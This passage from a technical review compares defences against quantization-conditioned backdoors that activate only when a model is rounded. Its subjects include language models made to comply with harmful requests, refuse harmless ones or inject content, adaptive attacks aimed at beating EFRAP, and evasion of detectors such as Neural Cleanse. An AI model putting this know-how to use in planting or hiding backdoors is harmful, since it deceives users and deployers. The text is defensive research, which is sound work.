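EFRAP's ablations left out one important combination, the activation term without the flip term. Layer-wise activation correction (LAC) comes close to that experiment. It starts from the quantized model and adjusts each layer's underlying weights until the layer's quantized output on calibration inputs matches that of the full-precision layer. Its objective does not reward flips, but some roundings still change when an adjusted weight crosses a midpoint, and a weight may move by more than one step.

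Li and colleagues base LAC on what they call activation drift. They removed 1,000 random neurons, one at a time, from a ResNet-18 attacked with PQBackdoor to see which mattered most to the backdoor. Quantization markedly shifted the outputs of an important neuron, even on clean pictures, but hardly changed those of an unimportant one. This would explain how clean calibration pictures can guide the repair of a backdoor they never activate. However, the researchers also saw drift in some neurons that seemed unrelated to the backdoor, and the amount of drift did not closely track a neuron's importance.

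Since the drift is larger on triggered inputs, a second step imitates such inputs without knowing the trigger. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which store the average and spread of the values they received during training. The attacker's training data included triggered pictures, so these statistics partly reflect them. The second step slightly changes the inputs to each layer so that they match the stored statistics more closely.

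On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and 8-bit PQBackdoor, LAC without this second step gave 86.05% accuracy and an ASR of 2.18%, compared with 86.52% and 2.38% for EFRAP. Preserving activations was therefore enough in this setting, without an explicit incentive to flip. This is surprising at 8 bits, where nearest rounding already keeps each layer's output fairly close to the original. Adding the second step lowered the ASR to 1.64% and its standard deviation from 1.77 points to 0.22.

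Li and colleagues infer from one attack on one network that advanced quantization methods with a similar objective are probably already immune to existing attacks. That evidence is too limited to support the inference. LAC itself sometimes left part of the backdoor active in later tests by Yang and colleagues. LAC can also move weights more freely than AdaRound, which only chooses between rounding up and down.

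Across the twelve main settings from the EFRAP tests, LAC with the second step kept ASR at or below 2.08%. Its ASR was lower than EFRAP's in eleven settings and equal in the other. EFRAP kept more accuracy in nine settings, by up to 2.2 points on Tiny ImageNet at 4 bits. Both papers report the same undefended figures, so they probably used the same attacked models, but LAC used 5% of the clean data and EFRAP only 1%.

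Li and colleagues also ran LAC on networks without a backdoor, a test that is missing for EFRAP. At 4 bits, LAC raised accuracy from 91.33% to 92.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.75% to 55.69% on Tiny ImageNet. At 8 bits, it changed accuracy by 0.6 points or less. A defender could reasonably apply it to every model.

### Moving the grid instead of the weights

OMSE, OCS and ACIQ still round every weight to the nearest value, but they change the clipping range or the scale of the grid.

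A small change of scale can alter many roundings at 8 bits. If the step between grid values grows by 1%, a weight that was 40 steps from zero is now 39.6 steps from zero, so its position between grid values has moved by 0.4 of a step. On a signed 4-bit grid, no unclipped weight is more than 8 steps from zero, so the same change moves its position by less than 0.1 of a step. The altered roundings need not add rounding error, because each weight still goes to the nearest grid value.

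The outcome depends on the network as well as the attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, OCS and ACIQ had both stopped CompArtifact, but on Tiny ImageNet neither fully did. These are the Tiny ImageNet results for ResNet-18 (clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent):

| Attack | Bits | OMSE | OCS | ACIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompArtifact | 8 | 56.89 / 47.07 | 55.68 / 59.74 | 56.78 / 10.11 |
| Qu-ANTI-zation | 8 | 55.72 / 22.95 | 55.49 / 50.84 | 54.64 / 99.40 |
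| PQBackdoor | 8 | 54.57 / 99.27 | 58.45 / 1.01 | 56.09 / 96.27 |
| CompArtifact | 4 | 43.96 / 0.38 | 0.50 / 94.88 | 48.19 / 65.82 |
| Qu-ANTI-zation | 4 | 43.26 / 85.11 | 0.59 / 3.44 | 47.47 / 96.18 |
| PQBackdoor | 4 | 52.13 / 91.13 | 1.12 / 0.01 | 45.74 / 96.87 |

The three methods have 36 results across the two datasets. Only five combine an ASR below 5% with a usable network, and four of those are at 8 bits, where changing the scale alters more roundings. OCS leaves the 4-bit Tiny ImageNet networks with about 1% accuracy or less, which Li and colleagues say does not usually happen to models without backdoors.

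Their paper does not report how far each method moved the step size. Differences in that distance could explain why the same method stops an attack on one network and not on another. A defender cannot tell in advance whether a method will work on a given network. Moving the grid also works poorly against an attacker who has trained for several grids at once, as Hong and colleagues did with Qu-ANTI-zation. None of the three methods brought that attack's success rate below 20% without destroying the network.

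## Does changing the rounding protect language models?

Changing the rounding stops most of the attacks that researchers have tried on small language models. The strongest of these defences, QuantGuard, kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 4% in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour that Seo and colleagues tested, but left it at 63% in the other. Random noise of the right strength did almost as well, so choosing the weights carefully may not matter much against these attacks.

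### What is different about a language model

An image classifier processes a picture once and gives one answer, but a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If rounding changes an early token, it can change the whole answer. For example, a reply that opens with an apology will probably go on to refuse the request. Seo and colleagues argue that EFRAP and layer-wise activation correction suit fixed inputs such as pictures, and that quantization errors accumulate as a language model generates text. Their comparison includes neither method, so it does not show how much this accumulation reduces the methods' effectiveness.

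The grids differ too. Tests on language models mostly use INT8, NF4 and FP4, three formats that need no calibration data. INT8 has equal steps. NF4 has 16 values that lie closer together near zero, where most weights are, and each small block of weights has its own scale. If the largest weight in a block has size 1, the step from 0 to the next value up is 0.080, while the step from 0.723 to 1 is 0.277. FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, also tends to have wider steps for larger weights.

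With unequal steps, the cost of a flip depends on the gap Δ between the two grid values on either side of the weight. The increase in squared error becomes Δ² − 2Δe, where e is the truncation error as before. Here are two weights on the NF4 grid:

| Weight lies between | Gap Δ | Error e | e as a share of Δ | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.039 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
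| 0.723 and 1 | 0.277 | 0.100 | 0.36 | 0.0213 |

The second weight has the larger error, but flipping it adds about 170 times as much squared error. A rule that flips the weights with the largest errors first would start with the wrong one. QVec happens to avoid this mistake because it flips a weight when e exceeds Δ / (2(1 + α)). At α = 0.3, this threshold is about 38% of the local gap, so QVec would flip the first weight and leave the second.

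Most people who run language models use a standard quantizer without modifying it, which helps attackers. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes insiders, who know which quantizer a company will use, from outsiders, who publish a model on a public hub and can only target common defaults. Reliance on standard quantizers also makes defences such as QVec, which leave the quantizer unchanged, more practical than EFRAP, which changes it.

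### The attacks used in the tests

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) presented the first quantization attack on language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. They made quantized models write insecure code, refuse reasonable requests, or insert content chosen by the attacker into their answers. Seo and colleagues call this attack ELQ.

*Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (Dong, Li and Guo, 2025) presents Q-Misalign, an attack that targets a model's safety training. The model refuses harmful requests at full precision but complies once it is quantized. According to Seo and colleagues, the effect persists after someone adapts the model further.

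ACL (adversarial contrastive learning), published by Song and colleagues in 2026, covers more behaviours and quantization settings and is often the strongest of the three. ACL made the quantized version of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, refuse 100% of harmless requests, compared with 11% for ELQ and 13% for Q-Misalign.

None of these attacks needs a trigger. All three hide the backdoor as described earlier for the Exploiting LLM attack, by repairing the full-precision behaviour without changing the rounded weights. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a different kind of attack, which plants extreme weights and is much harder to stop by changing the rounding.

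The three formats in these tests do not include GGUF, a more complex family of formats used by the popular programs ollama and llama.cpp. *Mind the Gap* presents the first attack on GGUF.

### How QuantGuard and FlipGuard work

*Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents QuantGuard, the method for language models most similar to EFRAP. Like EFRAP, it gives each rounding choice an adjustable variable. It optimizes these variables with three aims. An error-guided constraint encourages flipping rounding choices, a consistency term keeps the model's probabilities for possible next tokens close to the original ones, and a third term limits how far the weights move.

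Li and colleagues' EFRAP preserves the output of each layer separately, whereas QuantGuard's consistency term applies to the output of the whole model, so errors in different layers can offset each other. This term also covers the choice of the next token, which is what the user sees.

QuantGuard runs before quantization and does not modify the quantizer. To change which way a weight rounds, a defender therefore has to push the weight past the midpoint between two grid points, as QVec does. On a grid with s = 0.1, the weight 0.23 must move by at least 0.02 to round up to 0.3, while −0.146 must move by only 0.004 to round down to −0.2. In general, a weight with rounding error e must move by s/2 − e. A limit on weight movement therefore favours flipping weights with large rounding errors, even without the error-guided constraint.

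Zheng and colleagues tested QuantGuard on six language models, including versions of LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, in the INT8, FP4 and NF4 formats. They report that it reduced insecure code, injected content and needless refusals to about the level of a clean model. Their three scenarios did not include compliance with harmful requests.

The same researchers also proposed FlipGuard, a simpler method. Seo and colleagues describe it as modifying the weights with high quantization errors, without gradient-based optimization. This resembles Li and colleagues' early flipping experiment on image classifiers, and it has a similar weakness, a loss of accuracy at 4 bits.

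### How the defences compare

Seo and colleagues compared these methods while evaluating their own defence, ReQOR. They ran three attacks (ELQ, Q-Misalign and ACL) on each of four instruction-following models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights. With each attack, they tried to produce three behaviours: content injection, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and jailbreak (complying with harmful ones). They did not test insecure code.

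Each test used 150 prompts. Content injection counted as successful if the answer contained "McDonald's". Other language models judged the refusals and jailbreaks, and a jailbreak counted only if the answer gave real help with the harmful request. Most of the published rates are averages over three formats, so a difference of 0.22 percentage points is one answer out of 450.

To measure how changing the rounding affected the models' general performance, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. For each model, the table shows the highest of the nine average attack success rates, in per cent, and then the average change in MMLU score from the undefended quantized model, in percentage points.

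| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.56 / 0 | 88.22 / 0 | 100.00 / 0 | 95.11 / 0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.001 | 10.89 / −0.38 | 3.55 / −0.51 | 5.55 / −2.68 | 1.33 / +0.72 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.0001 | 47.56 / +0.48 | 33.11 / +1.09 | 43.33 / +1.74 | 6.66 / +2.74 |
| QVec | 2.89 / −5.92 | 4.22 / −5.55 | 6.22 / −11.44 | 1.78 / −4.87 |
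| QuantGuard | 1.78 / −0.28 | 3.78 / +0.44 | 63.00 / −0.30 | 1.33 / +1.41 |
| FlipGuard | 27.11 / −1.67 | 22.67 / −2.86 | 33.11 / −2.70 | 18.89 / −0.38 |
| ReQOR, rank 32 | 11.78 / +0.50 | 5.56 / +1.74 | 9.77 / +0.63 | 3.33 / +2.31 |
| ReQOR, full | 11.34 / +1.63 | 3.78 / +2.97 | 1.56 / +0.89 | 1.11 / +3.20 |

QuantGuard worked very well on three of the models and hardly changed their MMLU scores. On Qwen2.5-3B, it cut the ACL jailbreak's success rate from 88.22% to 0.22%. On Gemma-2-2B, it cut the same attack's success rate only from 91.67% to 63.00%, whereas QVec, FlipGuard and the stronger noise all cut it to zero.

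The Gemma figure is an average over NF4 and FP4 only. Seo and colleagues excluded INT8 because the full-precision model made for that test already complied with 66.67% of harmful requests, so the backdoor was not hidden. A defence that tries to restore full-precision behaviour could not be expected to remove it.

It is unclear why QuantGuard failed in the other two formats. In this comparison it was calibrated on 1,000 ordinary instructions, which provide little information about how the model handles harmful requests. But it stopped the same attack on the other three models despite the same limitation.

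### The difference between 8 and 4 bits

Averages over the three formats hide a pattern familiar from image classifiers, in which 8-bit flips are often too weak to stop the backdoor and 4-bit flips do more damage. It shows clearly in the separate results for the ACL jailbreak on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This table gives the MMLU score followed by ASR, both in per cent:

| Defence | INT8 | NF4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
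| None | 59.77 / 86.00 | 57.93 / 84.67 | 55.46 / 98.00 |
| FlipGuard | 59.40 / 68.00 | 55.11 / 0 | 46.89 / 0 |
| QVec | 54.34 / 0 | 28.34 / 0 | 26.16 / 0 |
| QuantGuard | 58.99 / 0 | 56.54 / 0 | 52.94 / 0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.001 | 58.42 / 0 | 56.40 / 0 | 54.37 / 0 |

Seo and colleagues fixed FlipGuard's main setting, apparently the share of weights it alters, at 15% for every format. At INT8, this barely harmed the model but left most of the backdoor in place. At FP4, it removed the backdoor but lowered the model's MMLU score by more than eight points.

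QVec's results at 4 bits are much worse than its zeros suggest. The jailbreak no longer works, but the model's exam score of 26.16% is close to what guessing would give, and a model that can no longer answer exam questions is unlikely to give competent help with a harmful request.

This damage occurs mostly with ACL. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, QVec lowered MMLU by an average of 1.1 points in the ELQ tests, 3.4 in the Q-Misalign tests and 13.2 in the ACL tests. ACL may leave more weights close to the midpoints between grid values. QVec would then flip many more weights than the 23% expected at α = 0.3 if rounding errors were evenly spread, whereas FlipGuard would still alter only 15%.

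The comparison is also somewhat unfair because it didn't use QVec as designed. Seo and colleagues used α = 0.3 throughout, but Yang and colleagues apply their accuracy tolerance to MMLU scores when they choose α for a language model. Under that procedure, a drop from 55% to 26% would have led them to try a smaller correction, which might have left part of the backdoor active, as happened with some image classifiers at 4 bits.

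Altering the weights can strengthen an attack. When the ACL attack was used to make Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse harmless requests, the undefended INT8 model refused 54.67% of them. Adding weak noise (σ = 0.0001) raised this to 84%, and FlipGuard raised it to 74%. The attack failed on the undefended FP4 model, which refused 1.33% of requests, but weak noise raised that rate to 29.33%. With QuantGuard, the refusal rate was 1.33% in all three formats.

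### Why does random noise work so well?

Adding noise with σ = 0.001 gave an average ASR within two percentage points of QuantGuard's in 34 of the 36 combinations. The exceptions were the Gemma jailbreak, where noise did far better, and over-refusal under ACL on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the average ASR was 10.89% with noise and 1.33% with QuantGuard. QuantGuard kept a higher MMLU score on every model, by 0.1 to 2.4 points, which is a modest advantage for a method that has to optimize every rounding choice.

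As suggested earlier for image classifiers, the likely reason is that the attacker's repair leaves many weights right at a midpoint. Noise of σ = 0.0001 is tiny compared with a 4-bit step. In an NF4 block whose largest weight is 0.06, the gap between zero and the next level is about 0.005, and this noise would flip fewer than 2% of weights if they were spread evenly across that gap. Yet in the ELQ jailbreak on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same noise cut the ASR at NF4 from 81.33% to 0.67%.

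Either a very small share of the weights carries this backdoor, or a large number of weights are unusually close to the midpoints. The second explanation fits the attack's design better. If it is right, every flipping method did well in these tests partly because of a weakness the three attacks share.

Weak noise was much less effective against ACL, leaving 47.56% of jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 43.33% on Gemma-2-2B. Both rates fell to zero when the noise was ten times stronger.

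A defender would have trouble choosing the right amount of noise. MMLU scores are enough to rule out σ = 0.01, which lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score to between 23% and 26%. But σ = 0.0001 gave a higher MMLU score than σ = 0.001 on all four models, so a defender who relied on MMLU alone would choose the weaker noise and could leave almost half of the attack working.

Seo and colleagues point out that FlipGuard's and QVec's designers also chose the final settings based on attack success, which a real defender cannot measure. QuantGuard and ReQOR do not need this information. In the comparison, QVec and FlipGuard ran with settings from the original studies, so they were not tuned to these particular attacks, but they may also have performed below their best.

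### Correcting the outputs and leaving the rounding alone

ReQOR accepts whatever roundings the quantizer chose and adds a small correction to the output of each linear layer, a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. Seo and colleagues first run the quantized model on 50 ordinary prompts, let it write up to 16 tokens for each, and record the inputs x that every such layer receives. They then compute how much quantization changes the layer's output on each of these inputs:

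c(x) = Wx − Q(W)x

Each c(x) is a list of numbers, one per output of the layer. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, gives the directions in which these lists vary most strongly. ReQOR keeps the r strongest directions as the columns of a matrix B and changes the layer's output to

Q(W)x + BBᵀ(W − Q(W))x

Multiplying by BBᵀ keeps the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and quantization shifts them by (3, 0.1) on one prompt and (−2, 0.1) on another. Almost all of the change is in the first output. With r = 1, ReQOR would restore the first output almost exactly and barely change the second.

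The ordinary prompts only determine which directions to restore. Along those directions, the layer gives the same output as the full-precision layer for any input, including one from a harmful request. ReQOR can therefore repair a jailbreak without using any harmful prompts, provided that the backdoor changes the outputs in directions that can also be found from ordinary prompts.

The correction uses extra memory, because the user has to store B and Bᵀ(W − Q(W)) along with the quantized weights. For a layer with 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs, r = 32 adds about 197,000 numbers to 9.4 million weights. This raised average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB across the four models and three formats.

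Restoring every observed direction raised memory use to 4.90 GiB. The full-precision models take 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, so storing them at 16 bits would take about 4.87 GiB. A user with that much memory could skip 4-bit or 8-bit quantization, which makes the full version of ReQOR more useful as an experiment than as a defence.

The practical comparison is therefore between QuantGuard and ReQOR at rank 32. QuantGuard's ASR was equal or lower in 31 of the 36 combinations, but it had the one severe failure, and its MMLU score was lower on every model. ReQOR's highest rate was 11.78%, for over-refusal under ACL on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Most of that came from INT8, where the model still refused 28.67% of harmless requests. With the full version of ReQOR it still refused 30.67%, so using too few directions was not the cause.

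Seo and colleagues also tested whether it matters which directions ReQOR restores. They used three combinations of attack and model, and this table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the three formats:

| What the correction restores | ACL content injection, Qwen2.5-3B | Q-Misalign over-refusal, Llama-3.2-3B | ELQ jailbreak, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.44 | 17.78 | 88.89 |
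| 32 strongest output directions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 random output directions | 64.31 | 12.36 | 85.42 |
| 32 weakest output directions | 75.11 | 15.78 | 86.22 |
| Single strongest output direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single strongest weight-error direction | 18.00 | 8.22 | 63.78 |

The last row uses the strongest pattern in the weight errors W − Q(W) and doesn't account for the weights' inputs. It was far less effective than a single direction taken from the outputs.

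This counts against relying on error size, but it does not directly test flipping the rounding of the weights with the largest errors. A direction in the error matrix combines the errors of many weights, and it may not line up with the weights whose individual errors are largest. QuantGuard and EFRAP also consider outputs when choosing which weights to flip, while FlipGuard and QVec use only the weights.

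The results also depend on which model generates the calibration text. With a single direction per layer, ReQOR removed the backdoor in all nine tests when the quantized model generated the text. When the full-precision model generated it, the ASR averaged 2.37% and reached 12.67% in the worst case. EFRAP takes its inputs from the full-precision model, so it may work poorly on language models for the same reason. However, Seo and colleagues compared the two sources of text only for methods that correct outputs.

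One of those was QERA, an existing method for recovering the accuracy that quantization loses. Seo and colleagues prove that it gives the same correction as ReQOR under certain conditions, including identical calibration inputs. Against the ELQ jailbreak on Gemma-2-2B at INT8, QERA and ReQOR both left an ASR of 6.67% with inputs recorded while the full-precision model processed supplied text, and 0% with inputs recorded while the quantized model generated its own.

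## When does the defence fail?

EFRAP withstood the few attacks that its designers built to beat it, but it cannot guarantee that the roundings it finds are safe. Changing the rounding also does little when extreme weights have widened the gaps between quantization levels, when the attacker runs the quantization, when the backdoor is already active at full precision, or when the model arrives already quantized.

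### Attacks designed to beat EFRAP

An adaptive attacker knows which defence the model will meet. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the training and knows how EFRAP works. They first trained a backdoor to work both under nearest rounding and when the defender flips every weight. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent):

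| Rounding | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| None (full precision) | 93.29 / 0.84 | 93.29 / 0.84 |
| Nearest | 93.36 / 100.0 | 88.42 / 100.0 |
| Every weight flipped | 92.12 / 98.57 | 41.36 / 99.88 |
| EFRAP | 92.16 / 1.74 | 92.35 / 1.12 |

At 8 bits, the attacker made a backdoor that survived full flipping, but EFRAP still removed it. Li and colleagues explain that EFRAP flips only some of the weights in each layer, so it produces neither of the two roundings the attacker prepared for. At 4 bits, full flipping moves the weights so far that the attacker could not keep the model accurate.

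The additive approximation used earlier suggests a more specific reason. In a made-up example with a step size of 1, two weights influence the attacker's target equally strongly. Nearest rounding moves one by 0.45 in the attacker's favour and the other by 0.05 against the attacker.

| Weights flipped | Push from the large-error weight | Push from the small-error weight | Total push towards the backdoor |
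|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.45 | −0.05 | +0.40 |
| Both | −0.55 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Only the large-error weight | −0.55 | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| Only the small-error weight | +0.45 | +0.95 | +1.40 |

In this approximation, a backdoor can survive both nearest rounding and full flipping only if the rounding errors that favour it are larger, on average, than those that oppose it. EFRAP tends to flip the weights with large errors, so this attack relies on the weights that EFRAP is most likely to change. The attack's failure is therefore weak evidence of how EFRAP would do against a better-aimed attack.

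Li and colleagues also tried to make the backdoor survive many different roundings. In one attack, they flipped a random selection of weights at every training step, trying shares from 1% to 40%. In another, they ran EFRAP during training and trained the backdoor to survive the result. Both attacks failed because either EFRAP removed the backdoor or the network became useless, usually with a clean accuracy below 20%. Li and colleagues suggest that the roundings changed too much from step to step for the training to converge.

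Simulating EFRAP fully would have taken too much compute. One run takes about 7 minutes, and the attack has about 39,000 training steps, so running EFRAP at every step would take 4,555 GPU-hours, or nearly 190 GPU-days, compared with 1.5 hours for the ordinary attack. The researchers instead ran EFRAP once every 50 steps and cut it from 10,000 iterations per layer to 1,000. If running time is proportional to the number of iterations, this added about nine hours.

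An attacker has options between nine hours and 190 days. EFRAP's results hardly change after 1,000 iterations, so running only that many at every step would closely approximate the full simulation in about 19 GPU-days. An attacker who hopes thousands of people will download the model might consider that worthwhile.

In these tests, three attacks made with limited effort failed on one type of network and one dataset. Other attacks might still succeed, and Li and colleagues leave more effective ones to future work. The people who ran the tests had also designed the defence. EFRAP failed in a few of the tests described earlier, against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

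The attacker chooses the full-precision weights, so they can predict the size of every rounding error on a standard grid and infer a good deal about which weights EFRAP will probably flip. However, they can't compute EFRAP's exact roundings in advance because they don't know which calibration pictures it will use.

### Why there is no guarantee

EFRAP measures how its rounding changes each layer's output, but only on clean inputs. Suppose one of a layer's inputs is zero for every calibration picture and the trigger raises it to 1. The weight on that input can round up or down without changing the clean output, so the activation term is the same for both choices. On a triggered picture, the two choices give outputs that differ by one full quantization step.

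A change ΔW to a layer's weights doesn't affect EFRAP's activation term if ΔW x = 0 for every calibration input x. Such changes exist whenever the calibration inputs don't cover all the directions in which the layer's input can vary. In tests on language models by Seo and colleagues, the inputs recorded from 50 ordinary prompts covered on average only 29.2% of each layer's input dimensions. EFRAP's 500 calibration pictures may cover more, because a convolutional layer processes many small patches of each picture.

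Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, showed that preserving a network's outputs on clean pictures does not stop it from responding to a trigger. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, they searched for roundings that changed each layer's output as little as possible on clean pictures and as much as possible on pictures with a square patch in the corner. At 4 bits, the rounded network was far more accurate on clean pictures than on patched ones, and the difference was smaller at 8 bits.

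EFRAP does not search for roundings that give good outputs on clean inputs but activate a backdoor, and it is unlikely to find one by chance in a clean model. In an attacked model, however, the attacker may have trained the weights so that many such roundings exist. The activation term could not distinguish these from safe roundings, so the defence would depend entirely on the flip term.

ReQOR has a similar weakness. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it against attacks whose effects barely show on ordinary inputs. In two of the harder settings, the attack success rate after applying the low-rank version of ReQOR ranged from 1.11% to 10.89%, depending on which ordinary text was used for calibration.

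### What if the backdoor depends on small errors?

EFRAP's flip term favours flipping weights with large rounding errors, so an attacker might try to make the backdoor depend on small ones. If all weights influence the output equally, nine with an error of 0.05s together contribute as much as one with an error of 0.45s, and a network with millions of weights has plenty of small errors to use.

Error-guided defences would flip few of these weights. QVec never flips a weight whose rounding error is below s/4 unless the defence's strength α is greater than 1. EFRAP could flip some of them to preserve a layer's output, but its flip term would only weakly favour doing so.

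Yet this kind of backdoor would be easy to remove if the defender did flip the right weights. As shown earlier, a flip reduces the push towards the backdoor by g × s, where g is the weight's influence, however small the rounding error. If every weight carrying the backdoor has an error of 0.05s, each contributes only g × 0.05s, so flipping 5% of them cancels the whole push. With errors of 0.45s, the defender would have to flip 45%.

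As a precaution, a defender could reverse the rounding direction of a small random share of the weights. If the rounding errors are evenly spread, doing this to a random 5% of the weights raises the average squared rounding error by 30%, five times as much as doing it to the 10% with the largest errors. This extra error is a real drawback, especially at 4 bits.

It is unclear whether an attacker could build a backdoor that relies only on small rounding errors. Smaller errors change the weights less, which makes it harder to get the quantized model to behave differently from the full-precision one. If every error were below 0.05s, the total weight change would be about a tenth of its usual size. None of the three adaptive attacks by Li and colleagues was designed to use small errors. Their early flipping experiment does not settle the question either, because PQBackdoor's designers had no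 reason to avoid large errors.

### Extreme weights that stretch the grid

The outlier attack in *Widening the Gap* requires that the attacker can put a few extremely large weights into the model and that the user's quantizer stretches its grid to include them. The grid steps then become so wide that many ordinary weights round to zero.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.07 and an evenly spaced 4-bit grid has 7 as its highest level, so the step size is 0.01. Adding one weight of 0.7 raises the step size to 0.1. A weight of 0.01, which the old grid stored exactly, is now a tenth of a step and rounds to zero. If the defence flips the rounding, the weight rounds up instead and becomes 0.1, ten times its original value. The error grows from 0.01 to 0.09, which multiplies the squared error by 81.

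When a weight is much smaller than one quantization step, a rounding defence can only choose between zero and a full step. Nearest rounding sets the weight to zero, while flipping the rounding makes it far too large relative to its original value.

Seo and colleagues tested this attack on three combinations of language model and harmful behaviour. The models behaved normally in BF16, a 16-bit format. The table shows averages over the eight settings in which quantization activated the attack:

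| Defence | ASR (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.17 | 63.40 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.001 | 58.67 | 62.02 |
| QVec | 65.58 | 62.25 |
| QuantGuard | 69.42 | 63.29 |
| ReQOR, rank 32 | 6.92 | 63.58 |
| ReQOR, full | 0.33 | 63.95 |

QuantGuard and random noise had stopped nearly all earlier attacks on language models, but they hardly affected this one. Seo and colleagues suggest that adjusting the rounding is not enough when the attack distorts the grid itself. ReQOR can do better because the grid doesn't limit the size of its corrections.

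The comparison did not include EFRAP or FlipGuard. EFRAP has the same two choices for each weight as QuantGuard, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better. Splitting the extreme weights, as OCS does, would address the cause more directly. But OCS destroyed the accuracy of attacked Tiny ImageNet models at 4 bits, so it would need careful testing here.

A user who checked only general performance would probably miss the attack, because quantization lowered the BF16 models' MMLU score of 64.50% by only 1.1 points.

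### When the attacker runs the quantization

Rounding defences assume that the defender controls the quantization tool. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption in their attack, QuRA. The attacker either has tampered with the rounding code in an open-source tool or works for a company that quantizes models for customers. The full-precision model is clean, and the attacker has no part in its training.

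QuRA builds partly on EFRAP. It also searches for roundings and keeps each layer's output on clean inputs close to the original, but its chosen flips add a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, with a trigger covering about 4% of the picture, it produced these results (clean accuracy alone for an ordinary quantizer, and clean accuracy followed by ASR for QuRA, in per cent):

| Network | Ordinary 4-bit | QuRA 4-bit | Ordinary 8-bit | QuRA 8-bit |
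|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.60 | 91.37 / 87.77 | 92.10 | 88.94 / 35.10 |
| VGG-16 | 90.32 | 89.68 / 99.87 | 91.13 | 90.49 / 61.31 |
| Vision transformer | 96.36 | 97.30 / 99.99 | 97.53 | 97.21 / 99.22 |

At 4 bits, rounding alone can give a clean network an almost perfect backdoor with little or no loss of accuracy. The attack is usually weaker at 8 bits. On ResNet-18 with Tiny ImageNet, it reached an attack success rate of 95.25% at 8 bits only by cutting clean accuracy from 53.40% to 20.48%. The vision transformer was vulnerable at both bit-widths. BERT, an older and fairly small language model, was also vulnerable at both on most of the text-classification tasks that Chen and colleagues tried.

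A user who still has the full-precision model, which contains no backdoor, can get a clean quantized model by quantizing it again with a trusted tool. Chen and colleagues also suggest comparing the weights before and after quantization. If a weight moved by more than half a step and clipping didn't cause the move, the tool flipped that weight.

Checking for flipped weights has a drawback for anyone who uses EFRAP or AdaRound, because both flip weights deliberately. Finding a flip does not show whether it was meant to improve accuracy, remove a backdoor or add one.

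Detectors help only if the attacker does not try to evade them. Neural Cleanse flagged seven of nine image models attacked with the basic version of QuRA. When Chen and colleagues adapted the trigger to evade detection, Neural Cleanse did not flag the target class in any of the nine models under either of the two strategies they used.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *LLMQuA* to large language models, whose quantization tools often provide no gradients. LLMQuA distorts the quantized weights directly, so the attack is not limited to choosing between rounding up and down. In a content-moderation task, it reduced accuracy by up to 67.91% on examples the model had previously classified correctly. In another test, it made models refuse more than 90% of the targeted requests. General performance hardly changed on average. Many of the tested defences either failed to detect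 the attack reliably or greatly increased the cost of running the model.

An attacker who controls only the calibration data has less power over EFRAP. Adding triggered pictures would hinder a quantization-conditioned backdoor, because the full-precision model classifies them correctly and EFRAP would try to preserve that behaviour. Leaving out some kinds of picture might work better, since the activation term would then constrain the roundings less.

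### Backdoors that are already active

EFRAP treats the full-precision model as a safe reference. If a backdoor is already active in that model, the attack doesn't depend on rounding, so changing how the weights are rounded doesn't reverse it. Keeping the layer outputs close to the original may also preserve the backdoor.

Ordinary backdoors often survive quantization easily. *Quantization Blindspots* tests BadNets, a standard attack with a small white square as the trigger, on ResNet-18. The networks classified either CIFAR-10 pictures or photographs of German traffic signs (clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent):

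| Dataset | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8 / 99.8 | 90.8 / 99.8 | 52.7 / 91.0 |
| Traffic signs | 96.0 / 99.4 | 96.0 / 99.4 | 95.6 / 99.3 |

The 8-bit results are weaker evidence than they appear. The experiment used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default leaves convolutional layers at full precision, and these make up most of ResNet-18. That could explain why none of the figures changed. The 4-bit test rounded the weights of every convolutional and fully connected layer. On CIFAR-10, this greatly reduced the network's ordinary accuracy, but the backdoor still worked 91% of the time.

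Yang tested EFRAP against nine ordinary backdoors on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 96.80% to 89.41%, and the whole improvement came from WaNet, an attack whose trigger slightly warps the entire picture. EFRAP cut WaNet's ASR from 96.91% to 28.54%. Across the other eight attacks, the average was 96.8% before EFRAP and 97.0% after it.

Yang's own defence, logit margin repulsion (LMR), is designed for both ordinary and conditioned backdoors. A logit is the raw score a classifier gives each class before it picks the highest. A backdoor raises the logit of the attacker's target class above the others. LMR tries to keep that logit so far below the others that neither the trigger nor the rounding can close the gap.

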